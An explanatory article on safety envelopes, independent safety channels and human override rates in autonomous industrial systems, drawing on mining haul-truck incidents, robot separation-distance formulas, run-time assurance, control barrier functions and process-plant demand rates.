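# Safety envelopes and human override rates as measures of trust in autonomous industrial systems

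## What are a safety envelope and a human override?

Autonomous industrial machines are vehicles, robots and process controllers that do physical work without a person directing each movement. A *safety envelope* is the set of states and actions (position, speed, force, temperature, pressure) in which the machine may operate, and a separate part of the control system enforces it. A *human override*, or operator override, occurs when a person, on their own initiative, stops the machine, changes its decision or takes control. Both are meant to prevent harm, but some companies and their advisers now also propose counting how often each takes effect and using the counts as evidence of how far people can trust the machine.

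Rohini Prasad and Chris Como, consultants at Deloitte, define *physical AI*, the current trade term, as AI that perceives, reasons and acts in the physical world through machines or control systems (*Engendering Technology Trust in Physical and Agentic AI*, Manufacturing Leadership Council). Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, includes mining systems among the uses of physical AI, along with automated vehicles, industrial robots and medical systems.

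Mines have run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, according to the manufacturer Komatsu. The company put its thousandth into service in April 2026, a model that carries 290 tonnes, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), defines an autonomous machine as one intended to accomplish its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control". People still drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads, and screens in their cabs show the stretch of road that each driverless truck is about to use. A controller told a researcher quoted in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) that one person in a control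 room looks after about 25 trucks on average.

### Two channels

If one program both set the truck's speed and checked whether that speed was safe, an error in setting the speed could easily recur in the check. Designers therefore separate the two tasks. In the scheme that the Manufacturing Leadership Council article recommends, a primary channel proposes and executes actions, while a functionally independent *safety channel* supervises them and intervenes when necessary.

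*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same design mathematically. The primary controller puts out a desired command, $u_{des}$. The safety mechanism receives that command and the machine's current state $x$ (for the truck, its position, heading and speed) and puts out $u_{act}$, the command that reaches the brakes and motors. It is designed to keep the state within the safety constraints and, as far as that allows, to keep $u_{act}$ close to $u_{des}$. On an empty haul road the two commands are identical. When a light vehicle pulls out ahead, the primary controller may still command 40 km/h, and the safety mechanism sends a braking command instead. Engineers have several ways of doing this, from switching to a backup controller to adjusting the command slightly.

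Because the safety channel does not depend on how the primary controller works, engineers can update the route planner, or replace it with a neural network, without repeating the whole safety verification. Checking a solution can also take much less computation than finding one. MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, bases a self-driving-car project on this difference.

An independent safety channel can still fail. Hobbs and colleagues warn that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed, and that a guarantee derived from a model of the machine no longer holds when the real machine differs too much from the model. The channel also has to detect what is around the truck. The 2019 keynote *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that a "doer/checker" pattern, another name for the two channels, might make planning safe, but that validating perception is likely to be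 much harder.

A safety envelope depends on a machine's speed as well as its position. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the rule "do not touch the wall", but it cannot brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. A driverless haul truck had left this smaller set before it collided with a manned water cart in August 2014. According to the regulator's report, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck detected the cart in its path but, at about 40 km/h (11 metres per second), could not stop in time. The cart's driver escaped with minor injuries.

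### The envelope and the operating domain

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions (site, weather, traffic, materials, tasks) that the machine is designed and approved for. Exponent distinguishes it from enforced limits on speed, force or stopping distance, and the difference matters most when the weather changes.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 driverless-truck incidents reported in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. Ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads. In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It slowed to 9 km/h in its lane, then left its programmed path. This triggered critical braking, and the truck slid into the earth bank at the side. The initial investigation indicated that the ramp had too much water on it. An engineering analysis concluded that the truck "operated as designed", but Burgess-Limerick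 and colleagues say that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response.

So the truck enforced its limits on a surface for which those limits were probably wrong. People are largely responsible for keeping it off such surfaces. The Department of Mines and Petroleum cites stopping operations in adverse weather as an example of a primary control. The controller cannot see the road surface directly and depends on colleagues in the pit to report its condition.

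### Four events under one word

A truck may stop unexpectedly for quite different reasons, and some of the most important events do not stop it at all.

| Event | Who or what acts | On whom or what | With the haul truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope intervention | The safety channel, without a person | The machine | A vehicle comes too close, and the safety channel slows the truck |
| Operator override | A person, on their own initiative | The machine | A controller stops a truck that would have driven on |
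| Assistance request | The machine | A person | A truck that cannot complete its tipping task signals the control room |
| Bypass | A person, with or without permission | The safety envelope | A technician disables a sensor, and the truck keeps running |

In practice, "override" covers all four rows. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council article, the safety channel "constrains or overrides" the primary one. In a mining study quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the word refers to controllers tipping a load remotely after a truck has failed to complete the task, which is answering an assistance request if the truck flagged the failure. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists "overriding an alarm condition", the use closest to a bypass, among the human errors that can create a safety risk.

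A near miss in December 2019 shows why the difference matters. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, a communications trailer failed and vehicles near two driverless trucks lost contact with the network. The haulage system projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles, which held both trucks in "exception" mode with their brakes on. Staff did not recognise this as an envelope intervention. They believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not resume, so they sent two operators to recover them by hand, as if the trucks had requested assistance.

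Meanwhile, staff followed instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one that had lost contact, the bubble disappeared. This unintentionally defeated the envelope, so it counts as a bypass. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, which is a clear case of operator override, and the other moved out of the way.

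A count of "human interventions" that night could easily have included the man in the cab but omitted the deactivation that set the trucks moving. WorkSafe Western Australia listed the ability of personnel to override functions designed as critical safety controls as a contributory cause. It also noted that the trucks were in exception mode, not suspended, so they were unsafe to approach even when stationary.

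*Exposure* is the amount of operation observed, measured in hours, kilometres, work cycles or decisions. The *override rate* is the number of operator overrides divided by exposure. For example, six overrides in 2,000 truck-hours give a rate of three per thousand hours. The rate excludes envelope interventions, assistance requests and bypasses, which are counted separately.

There are different kinds of overrides and interventions. A *nuisance intervention* is one the envelope makes when there is no real hazard. Most haulage systems stop a truck when other equipment comes close, so inaccurate location data can interfere with haulage, as *Optimizing Autonomous Haulage*, an article in the trade magazine E&MJ, reported. A truck may brake for a vehicle that is well out of its way.

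An override is *justified* if, as far as later review can tell, the outcome would have been worse without it. The clearest case in the Western Australian records involves a driverless drill rig. In May 2018, the rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had entered its boundary incorrectly in the control system. Workers saw it and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. The rig had not crossed the boundary in the software, so the safety channel had no boundary violation to respond to. It is hard to know whether the rig's obstacle detection would have stopped it anyway, and most judgements that an override was justified involve the same uncertainty.

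### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trustworthiness* is how well the machine actually performs and keeps people safe. *Trust* is a person's belief or attitude about how well it will perform. *Reliance* is whether the person leaves the machine in control.

The three do not always go together. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the incident rate for manned and driverless haul trucks combined fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless haulage, according to a study that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite. That figure is evidence about trustworthiness, but it does not measure what anyone at the mine believed. In January 2018, at a mine in the same state, a driverless truck began to turn right at an intersection as a light vehicle came the other way. The truck braked to a stop. The driver of the light vehicle, who should have given way, drove on and passed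 less than 10 metres in front of the truck.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think it likely that the driver trusted the truck to stop and went ahead on purpose, which they call over-trust. That is a reasonable guess, but the replay of the incident shows only that the driver relied on the truck to avoid the collision. The replay would look the same if the driver had been distracted, and they also allow for a lapse of awareness. The truck did stop, so any trust was well placed that day, but they note that the same behaviour on a wet road could plausibly kill someone.

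It is also hard to tell why a controller lets a truck carry on. The controller may have confidence in it, or may be busy with the other 24 trucks.

### The 2026 trust scorecard

Prasad and Como's article ends with a "trust scorecard", a list of six groups of factors that a manufacturer might use to assess trust in physical AI and in software agents. "Override frequency" is listed among the operational factors, with downtime, repair time and exception rate. "Safety envelope interventions" are listed with near misses and validation coverage. Other groups cover data quality, model performance (including how often the model misses safety-critical events), the workforce and the supply chain.

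Only one item on the list, "operator confidence", is trust in the strict sense. The consultants group it with training completion and workforce adoption. Model performance belongs to trustworthiness. Override frequency is closer to reliance, provided that it counts overrides by people. The Manufacturing Leadership Council article leaves that unclear, because it earlier uses the verb "override" for the safety channel.

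The scorecard comes from a consultancy, and it suggests that manufacturers work with an adviser on such assessments, a service that consultancies sell. It lists factors that an assessment "may include", and the list is a sensible enough checklist. But it gives no thresholds, so a mine manager could not learn from it whether three overrides per thousand truck-hours is good or bad, or whether hours are the right measure of exposure to divide by. It also offers no validation, such as a comparison showing that sites with fewer overrides went on to have fewer accidents.

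An override rate alone does not show whether a higher or lower rate is better. Ariki Ono, who runs a Japanese technology company, argues in an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum that workers need clear authority to override AI and ways to do so that do not penalise them (Ono, in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*). A mine that followed this advice would expect and want some overrides. If it then scored every override as a loss of trust, it would be giving its staff a lower score for using the authority it had given them.

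Suppose such a mine reports fewer overrides and more envelope interventions this quarter than last. Its trucks may have improved so much that controllers seldom need to act, while a new, more cautious braking limit adds harmless stops. Or the controllers may have more trucks to watch and now miss problems they used to catch, leaving the safety channel to catch them. Both explanations would produce the same two figures on the scorecard, so the counts alone can't show which is right.

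## How is a safety envelope calculated and enforced?

Engineers calculate a safety envelope by working backwards from the outcomes they want to exclude to the *safe set*, the states from which the machine can still avoid those outcomes. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be this set and $U$ the commands that the brakes, motors or valves can execute. For every state $x$ in $\mathcal{C}$, there must be some command $u$ in $U$ that keeps the next state in $\mathcal{C}$. Control theorists call a set with this property *controlled invariant*.

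The haul truck that hit a water cart in 2014 was travelling at about 11 metres per second. Suppose such a truck needs one second to detect an obstacle and apply its brakes, which then slow it by 2 metres per second every second on a dry road. It covers 11 metres before braking starts and $v^2/2a$, or about 30 metres, while braking. The truck is therefore in the safe set when it is 50 metres from a parked cart, but not at 35 metres. The safety channel has to respond to the cart while the truck is at least 41 metres away, because after that no available command will prevent the collision.

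Rain shrinks the safe set. If a wet road halves the truck's braking deceleration, the truck needs about 72 metres to stop, so at 50 metres it can no longer stop in time, even though its speed and position are the same.

### Keeping a robot away from a person

A robot arm working beside a person poses much the same problem, except that the person can also move. A common solution is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the safety channel slows or stops the robot when that distance becomes too short for its speed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included the method in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since added it to its standard for robot cells, ISO 10218-2, where it is listed as clause 5.14.5 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann,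 Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the distance formulas are now in a binding annex, so firms that assemble robot cells no longer have to combine a general standard with a separate specification.

The formulas give the *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance permitted between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reproduces the specification's version:

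$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The robot covers $S_r$ during its reaction time and $S_s$ while braking. $C$ allows for how far a part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the robot brakes with a constant deceleration $a$, the sum takes a form that engineers can work out on paper. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022) use it in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*:

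$$S_p = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v$. $T_r$ is the reaction time, $v/a$ is the stopping time, and $C$ now covers all the allowances.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, and the allowances total 0.30 metres. The table gives the result and two variations.

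| Contribution (metres) | Example | 0.2 s more delay | Half the robot speed and stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Robot before braking | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Allowances | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.19** | **1.71** | **0.79** |

More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's walking, because the person keeps walking for the whole 0.4 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. The robot's movement adds only 0.25 metres.

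Delay also increases the required distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving until the brakes act. An extra 0.2 seconds of perception adds $(1.6 + 1.0) \times 0.2 = 0.52$ metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses separate terms for sensor delay and control-system delay in its version of the formula, and multiplies both by the sum of the two speeds. A more capable but slower sensor therefore requires more floor space, unless the robot slows down.

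Halving the robot's speed halves its stopping time if the deceleration stays the same. With the original reaction time, the required distance falls to about 0.79 metres, mostly because the person has less time to walk towards the robot before it stops.

Engineers can also turn the formula round, taking the distance $S$ as given and solving for the highest permitted speed. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi obtain:

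$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 - 2a(C - S)} - aT_r - v_h$$

With the example's figures, the robot may approach at about 1.8 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.78 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. The same figures require it to stand still at 0.46 metres, which is slightly too short a distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports that, where no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second at separations above half a metre and 2.0 below it. At 2.0, the standstill distance is 0.50 metres.

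The rule is meant to ensure only that the robot has stopped by the time a person reaches it. The person can still walk into the stopped robot, so the safe set includes states in which someone is leaning on a stationary arm.

### Fixed fields and calculated volumes

Many cells use a simpler arrangement than a continuously calculated distance. A laser scanner monitors a fixed *protective field* around the robot and a wider *warning field* around that. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes cells where the robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows steadily as a person crosses that field, and stops if they enter the protective field.

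A larger protective field lets the robot move faster, but the robot has to stop and restart each time someone walks through the field on their way to somewhere else. Shrinking the field reduces these stops, but the robot then has to move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy load may rule out harder braking.

Bajrami and colleagues looked for the best compromise by using a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. Software then replayed the recorded paths against each possible field and counted the stops each field would have caused. For each field, it compared the time lost to stops with the time lost to a lower speed.

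The proposal for one cell was to reduce the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. The same reduction would lower the top speed of the robot in the worked example from about 1.6 to 1.3 metres per second, so it would be worthwhile only where people often walk past. Productivity in the two test cells rose by 9% on average, but non-disclosure agreements keep most of the data private, and the published figures do not show how much of the rise came from the fields. Under this method, identical robots with identical fields will stop at different rates if one stands beside a busy walkway, so a robot's stop rate is partly a measure of foot traffic.

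More elaborate systems replace the fixed field with a volume that they recalculate as the robot moves. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes one such volume as the space that any moving part of the robot, including its tool and whatever the tool is holding, might sweep through if the robot had to stop now. Other systems also calculate everywhere the person could reach in the time the robot takes to stop. They deliberately overestimate both volumes and let the robot keep moving if the two do not overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots can work this way with a person only about 0.2 metres away. That is less than half the standstill distance in the example, but the method requires continuous measurement of the person's pose.

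### Switching to a simple controller

Once a formula has set the limit, the safety channel needs a way to enforce it. One way is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified thoroughly. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a new flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

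Imagine a warehouse vehicle that travels at 2 metres per second. Its backup controller does only one thing, which is to brake in a straight line at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.0 metre to stop. Ten times a second, a monitor runs through the same steps:

1. It reads the vehicle's position and speed, and the command from the complex controller.
2. It predicts where the vehicle will be one cycle later if that command goes through.
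3. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the vehicle from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it hands control to the backup at once.

Suppose the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop and a pallet is 1.3 metres ahead. The predicted distance after one cycle is 1.1 metres, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the predicted distance is 0.9 metres, so the backup takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still 1.1 metres away, and stops it 10 centimetres short of the pallet. If the monitor had checked only the current distance, it would have allowed the command at 1.1 metres, and by the following check the vehicle would have been too close to stop in time.

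Engineers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it takes over as soon as the state is barely safe, it may repeat the command that caused the problem, and the vehicle will lurch as control switches back and forth. To prevent this, engineers commonly require some extra safety margin before returning control.

Aviation engineers developed the same idea under the name *run-time assurance*, a term the Manufacturing Leadership Council article also uses for enforcing a robot's envelope. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, and later extended it to aircraft systems in general. The practice puts a monitor and a switch around a "complex function", with a recovery function ready to take over.

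This works only if the recovery action is safe in every state where the monitor might trigger it. For a forklift, that action is usually braking. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its recovery function must keep it flying.

### Adjusting the command

Switching replaces the whole command, even where a small correction would have been enough. A *control barrier function* allows the safety channel to make the small correction. It assigns to each state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is positive well inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The safety channel then enforces this condition:

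$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Engineers choose the positive constant $\alpha$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it, where the right-hand side is zero. If the condition always holds, $h$ never drops below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so a machine that starts inside the set stays inside.

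In every cycle, a filter searches for the permitted command that differs least from the one the primary controller wants:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

For many machines, enforcing the safety envelope means solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to keep up with the controls. *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (Ames et al., 2019) covers the theory.

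For the warehouse vehicle, let $h$ be the distance left to the pallet. That distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the vehicle can keep its speed of 2 metres per second until it is 2 metres from the pallet. It must then slow to 1 metre per second by 1 metre away and to 0.5 metres per second by half a metre away.

The guarantee fails if $\alpha$ is badly chosen. If $\alpha$ were 4, the vehicle could continue at full speed until it was half a metre from the pallet, but it needs a full metre to brake. The condition would then require a deceleration that the vehicle cannot produce, and the filter would have no valid command to choose. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in the function, for example $h = d - v^2/2a$, where $d$ is the distance to the pallet. As with the haul truck in the rain, the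 guarantee holds only if every command in $U$ is one the machine can carry out.

The two methods also record different numbers of interventions. In the Simplex version, the vehicle's approach to the pallet produces one switch. With the filter, at $\alpha = 1$ and ten cycles a second, the safety channel changes the command about 30 times between 2 metres and 10 centimetres. A count of envelope interventions therefore depends on whether these changes are treated as one event or as separate events.

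### Nested limits in a process plant

In a chemical plant, the limits are more often pressures, temperatures and levels than distances, and engineers nest them inside one another. For example, a reactor might normally run at 9 to 10 bar, with an alarm at 12 bar, an automatic shutdown (a *trip*) at 14 and a relief valve that opens at 16. These figures are invented, but the order is typical.

Suppose the cooling fails and the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute. The ordinary controller responds but cannot keep the pressure in the normal band. When the alarm sounds, the operator has ten minutes before the pressure reaches 14 bar, which may be long enough to find a closed valve and open it. If the operator does not fix the problem in time, a separate safety system with its own pressure sensor cuts off the feed. Its valve may take half a minute to close, during which the pressure rises by another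 0.1 bar, so a trip at 14 leaves plenty of room below 16. If the safety system also fails, the pressure forces the relief valve open without any computer.

The faster the process can change, the wider the gaps between the limits must be. If the pressure rose by 2 bar a minute, the operator would have one minute between the alarm and the trip, barely enough to read the alarm and work out what was wrong. An engineer could then lower the alarm limit, which would cause more false alarms, or treat the trip as the first real protection and not count on the operator at all. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires designers to assess how much each layer of protection can contribute.

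Crossing each successive limit has more serious consequences. An alarm takes up an operator's attention, a trip stops production, and an open relief valve may release chemicals. An AI program that optimises the process normally works in the innermost band, and the outer limits do not depend on it.

### A complete system: cooling a data centre

In August 2018, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described an AI controller that combined several of these ideas. An earlier version recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. The new version applied the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the safeguards.

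Every five minutes, the controller took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The controller discarded low-confidence actions, checked the rest against a list of safety constraints that the operators had written, and picked the one predicted to use the least energy. It sent the instructions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

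Operators could leave AI control at any time, which would count as an operator override. Conventional control rules then took over, and the system could also fail over to them automatically. DeepMind limited the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result.

The company reported that energy savings grew from about 12% at the start to around 30% after nine months. Its announcement did not include how often operators left AI control or how often the local system rejected an instruction, so it is more informative about the envelope's design than its use. The design also benefited from the slow pace of a cooling plant, which usually leaves time to check an instruction twice and discuss it, whereas the robot in the earlier example has a tenth of a second.

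*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites outside Google's data centres, and listed staying within the constraints as one of the difficulties. In 2024, engineers at Meta reported that a controller trained in a simulator had cut the energy used by supply fans by about 20% in a pilot at the company's data centres.

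### Hazards that nobody modelled

An envelope protects only against the hazards that its designers wrote into it, as the drill rig with the wrongly entered boundary showed.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and tests that merely succeeded. It describes safe control methods as rigorous under *modelled* dynamics, so the warning from Hobbs and colleagues about machines that differ from their models also applies to proofs about barrier functions.

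They also point to dangers that a limit on a single movement cannot catch. A robot may misunderstand an instruction at the start of a task, then make several competent-looking movements before it does any harm. For example, it might mistake a bottle of solvent for water, carry it slowly and gently across the room, and set it down beside a heater. Its speed, force and distance from people would all be within limits. An envelope could prevent this only if someone had thought to forbid placing solvent near a heater, and if the robot could recognise the solvent.

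Stopping is not always safe for humanoid robots. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop where it is, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Wen (2026) argues in *Toward Machine Risk Perception* that limits on force and distance, which halt a robot when it crosses a threshold, are insufficient for humanoids.

Wen gathered 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos, and sorted them into twelve types of accident. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, and movements caused by perception errors accounted for 13. These figures are not accident rates, because half of the events came from videos and the number of hours of walking without an accident is unknown. A distance limit would have to handle accidents like these, and in about 73% of them, two or more warning signs, such as a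 slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Wen proposes that the robot estimate the probability of an accident from such signs and become more cautious before reaching a limit. Wen defines "trust" as one minus this probability, so the term refers to the robot's estimate of its own safety rather than a person's belief. Wen demonstrates the method in a simulated fall. The idea is plausible but still needs to be tested on a real robot.

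### Wrong readings

Even a well-chosen limit fails if the safety channel has the wrong measurement. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded after the tank's level gauge stuck during filling. According to the British regulators' report *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the alarms that depended on the gauge never sounded because the recorded level stayed below their limits. An independent switch, meant to shut off the flow at a higher level, also failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

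The Buncefield depot had nested limits, but one stuck gauge disabled several of them at once. To prevent this, engineers give a trip its own sensor and test it. Buncefield's separate switch was the right idea, but it failed because a padlock was missing.

The $Z_d$ term in the separation formula adds distance in case the sensor's measurement of a person's position is off by a few centimetres. No realistic value of $Z_d$ makes up for a sensor that does not detect the person at all.

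### Learned perception in the safety channel

Missed detections become more important when the safety channel relies on a neural network. Such networks are attractive because, as Bricher and Müller point out, laser scanners cannot tell a person from any other moving object, so a robot may slow down for a passing trolley. Their experimental system uses a camera and neural networks to detect people, and in some versions individual body parts, and adjusts the robot's speed accordingly. It cut task time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They describe the work as a feasibility study and say the system is not a certified or deployable safety system.

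Even measuring the delay, the easier part of the problem, takes care. They had the robot's controller switch on a light bulb in view of the camera, and timed how long the system took to detect it, process the image and slow the robot. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. They repeated the test for 300 seconds with each network. The longest delay recorded in that time may not be the longest possible, and they accept that a compliant system would need extra margin for hardware faults and communication delays. In the worked example, each additional tenth of a second would add 26 centimetres to the required separation distance.

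Engineers can time a delay, but it is much harder to establish how often a network will fail to detect someone who is crouching, half hidden or dressed unlike the people in its training images. Bajrami and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their camera out of the safety channel. A perception error could make their recommended field size wrong, but a safety engineer reviewed the recommendation, and the laser scanner still stopped the robot. The two companies would not otherwise have allowed the camera into their working cells.

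NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has taken the opposite approach with Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software for robot safety. One of its designs, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around a building to supervise robots and vehicles. The following description comes from the company.

When an autonomous forklift loads a trailer, its onboard sensors can mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, which makes it crawl or stop. In NVIDIA's design, neural networks analyse camera images to track people and the forklift. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, a decision program temporarily switches off, or *mutes*, the onboard safety system so that the forklift can work at full speed. The program switches the system back on when a worker steps into the area.

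Muting is an established technique, and ISO 10218-2 covers it separately from overriding protective devices. Here, though, the decision to mute depends on learned perception. This kind of muting also fits none of the usual event categories. It is not a bypass, because a computer rather than a person switches off the protection, but the forklift loses the same protection either way.

NVIDIA runs the decision program on a part of the chip that is physically isolated from the main AI processor. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, such as those of a suddenly darkened warehouse, and restores the onboard protection if it finds any. The company says that TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification firm, has inspected the safety concept. That is some independent support, but approval of a concept is weaker evidence than certification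 of a forklift at work in a particular warehouse, which NVIDIA's process leaves to outside agencies.

The company also says that this design means safety and productivity are "no longer in tension". Its announcement gives no figures for judging this claim, such as how often the cameras miss a person or how long the system takes to restore the protection. The software discards reports that arrive too late so that it always acts on recent information, but the forklift should still respond to a late report that a worker has entered the area. The connection monitor may be meant to catch such cases, but the company does not explain what happens if it doesn't.

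The monitor for unfamiliar images may well detect a lighting failure, but a worker hidden behind a pallet in a normally lit warehouse may not make the image look unusual. Kim and colleagues consider intervention triggered by uncertainty an immature part of their field. If the cameras miss that worker, the onboard protection stays off and the system records no envelope intervention, just as it would on a shift when nobody came near.

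## What does it mean when the envelope acts often, or people switch it off?

Oil refineries and chemical plants track how often a process leaves its safe operating limits or a safety system has to act, and treat these events as early warnings of an accident. The usual four-tier scheme comes from Recommended Practice 754 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of hazardous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers these early warnings, along with other challenges to the safety systems. Tier 4 covers how well staff follow routine safety practices, such as completing inspections on time.

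A *demand* is a situation in which a safety system should act, whether or not it does. In the reactor described earlier, a pressure of 14 bar is a demand on the automatic shutdown. If the shutdown works, nothing leaks, so the event stays in Tier 3 and never reaches Tier 1 or 2. A plant therefore has many more Tier 3 events to learn from than accidents. The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes Tiers 3 and 4 as *leading indicators*, meaning they should get worse before the accident figures do.

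Goteti, in *KPIs for installed SIS*, a presentation from the automation company Honeywell, explains that Tiers 1 and 2 suit public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual sites. API's industry survey likewise collects Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. A likely reason is that sites set their limits differently. A plant with a cautious limit will record more excursions than one that runs the same process in the same way with a looser limit. A manager can compare one site's count from month to month, as long as the limits stay the same, but can't use it to rank sites. The same applies to the "safety envelope interventions" on a trust scorecard.

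### Demand rates

The *demand rate* is the number of demands per year. Process-plant designers who follow IEC 61511 estimate this rate and then decide how reliable the safety function has to be. A function that faces no more than one demand a year works in *low-demand mode*, and engineers express its reliability as an average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If no other protection stands behind it, then approximately:

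$$f_{accident} = f_{demand} \times PFD$$

If designers expect one demand every ten years and install a shutdown with a PFD of 0.01, they can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the plant's log shows one demand every year, the expected accident rate rises to once in 100 years, even though the shutdown is as reliable as its designers promised and has worked every time. Chemical Processing warns that underestimating how often demands occur leads engineers to specify too weak a safety function, which can raise the risk by an order of magnitude. IEC 61511 requires plants to check the real demand rate against the assumed one.

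Ten extra stops a year are a serious warning in a reactor but may be insignificant in a robot cell beside a busy walkway, where people may enter the protective field several times an hour. If the scanner fails there, someone will probably walk in before the next scheduled test finds the fault. The accident rate therefore depends mainly on how often the scanner fails, and a few more entries per hour barely affect it.

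### Two readings of one count

An autonomous machine may trigger its envelope often because it routinely operates close to its limits. A route planner that drives at full speed until the safety channel brakes is using that channel for ordinary control, although Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists control and protection as separate functions. Each stop may succeed, but the vehicle relies on the safety channel far more than its designers intended.

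Alternatively, the limits may be too tight, or the sensors too prone to false readings, so that most of the stops are nuisance interventions. Loosening the limits would reduce these stops but also let some real hazards through.

Suppose a warehouse's vehicles have 10,000 encounters a month with people and objects, ten of which would end in a collision if the safety channel did nothing. The channel stops the vehicle in 99% of these dangerous encounters and 1% of the harmless ones. Managers could either loosen the limit, so that the channel stops the vehicle in 95% of the dangerous encounters and 0.2% of the harmless ones, or improve the planner, which would halve the number of dangerous encounters.

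| Average per month | Stops for real hazards | Nuisance stops | All stops | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 | 0.10 |
| Looser limit | 9.5 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 0.50 |
| Better planner, original limit | 5.0 | 100.0 | 104.9 | 0.05 |

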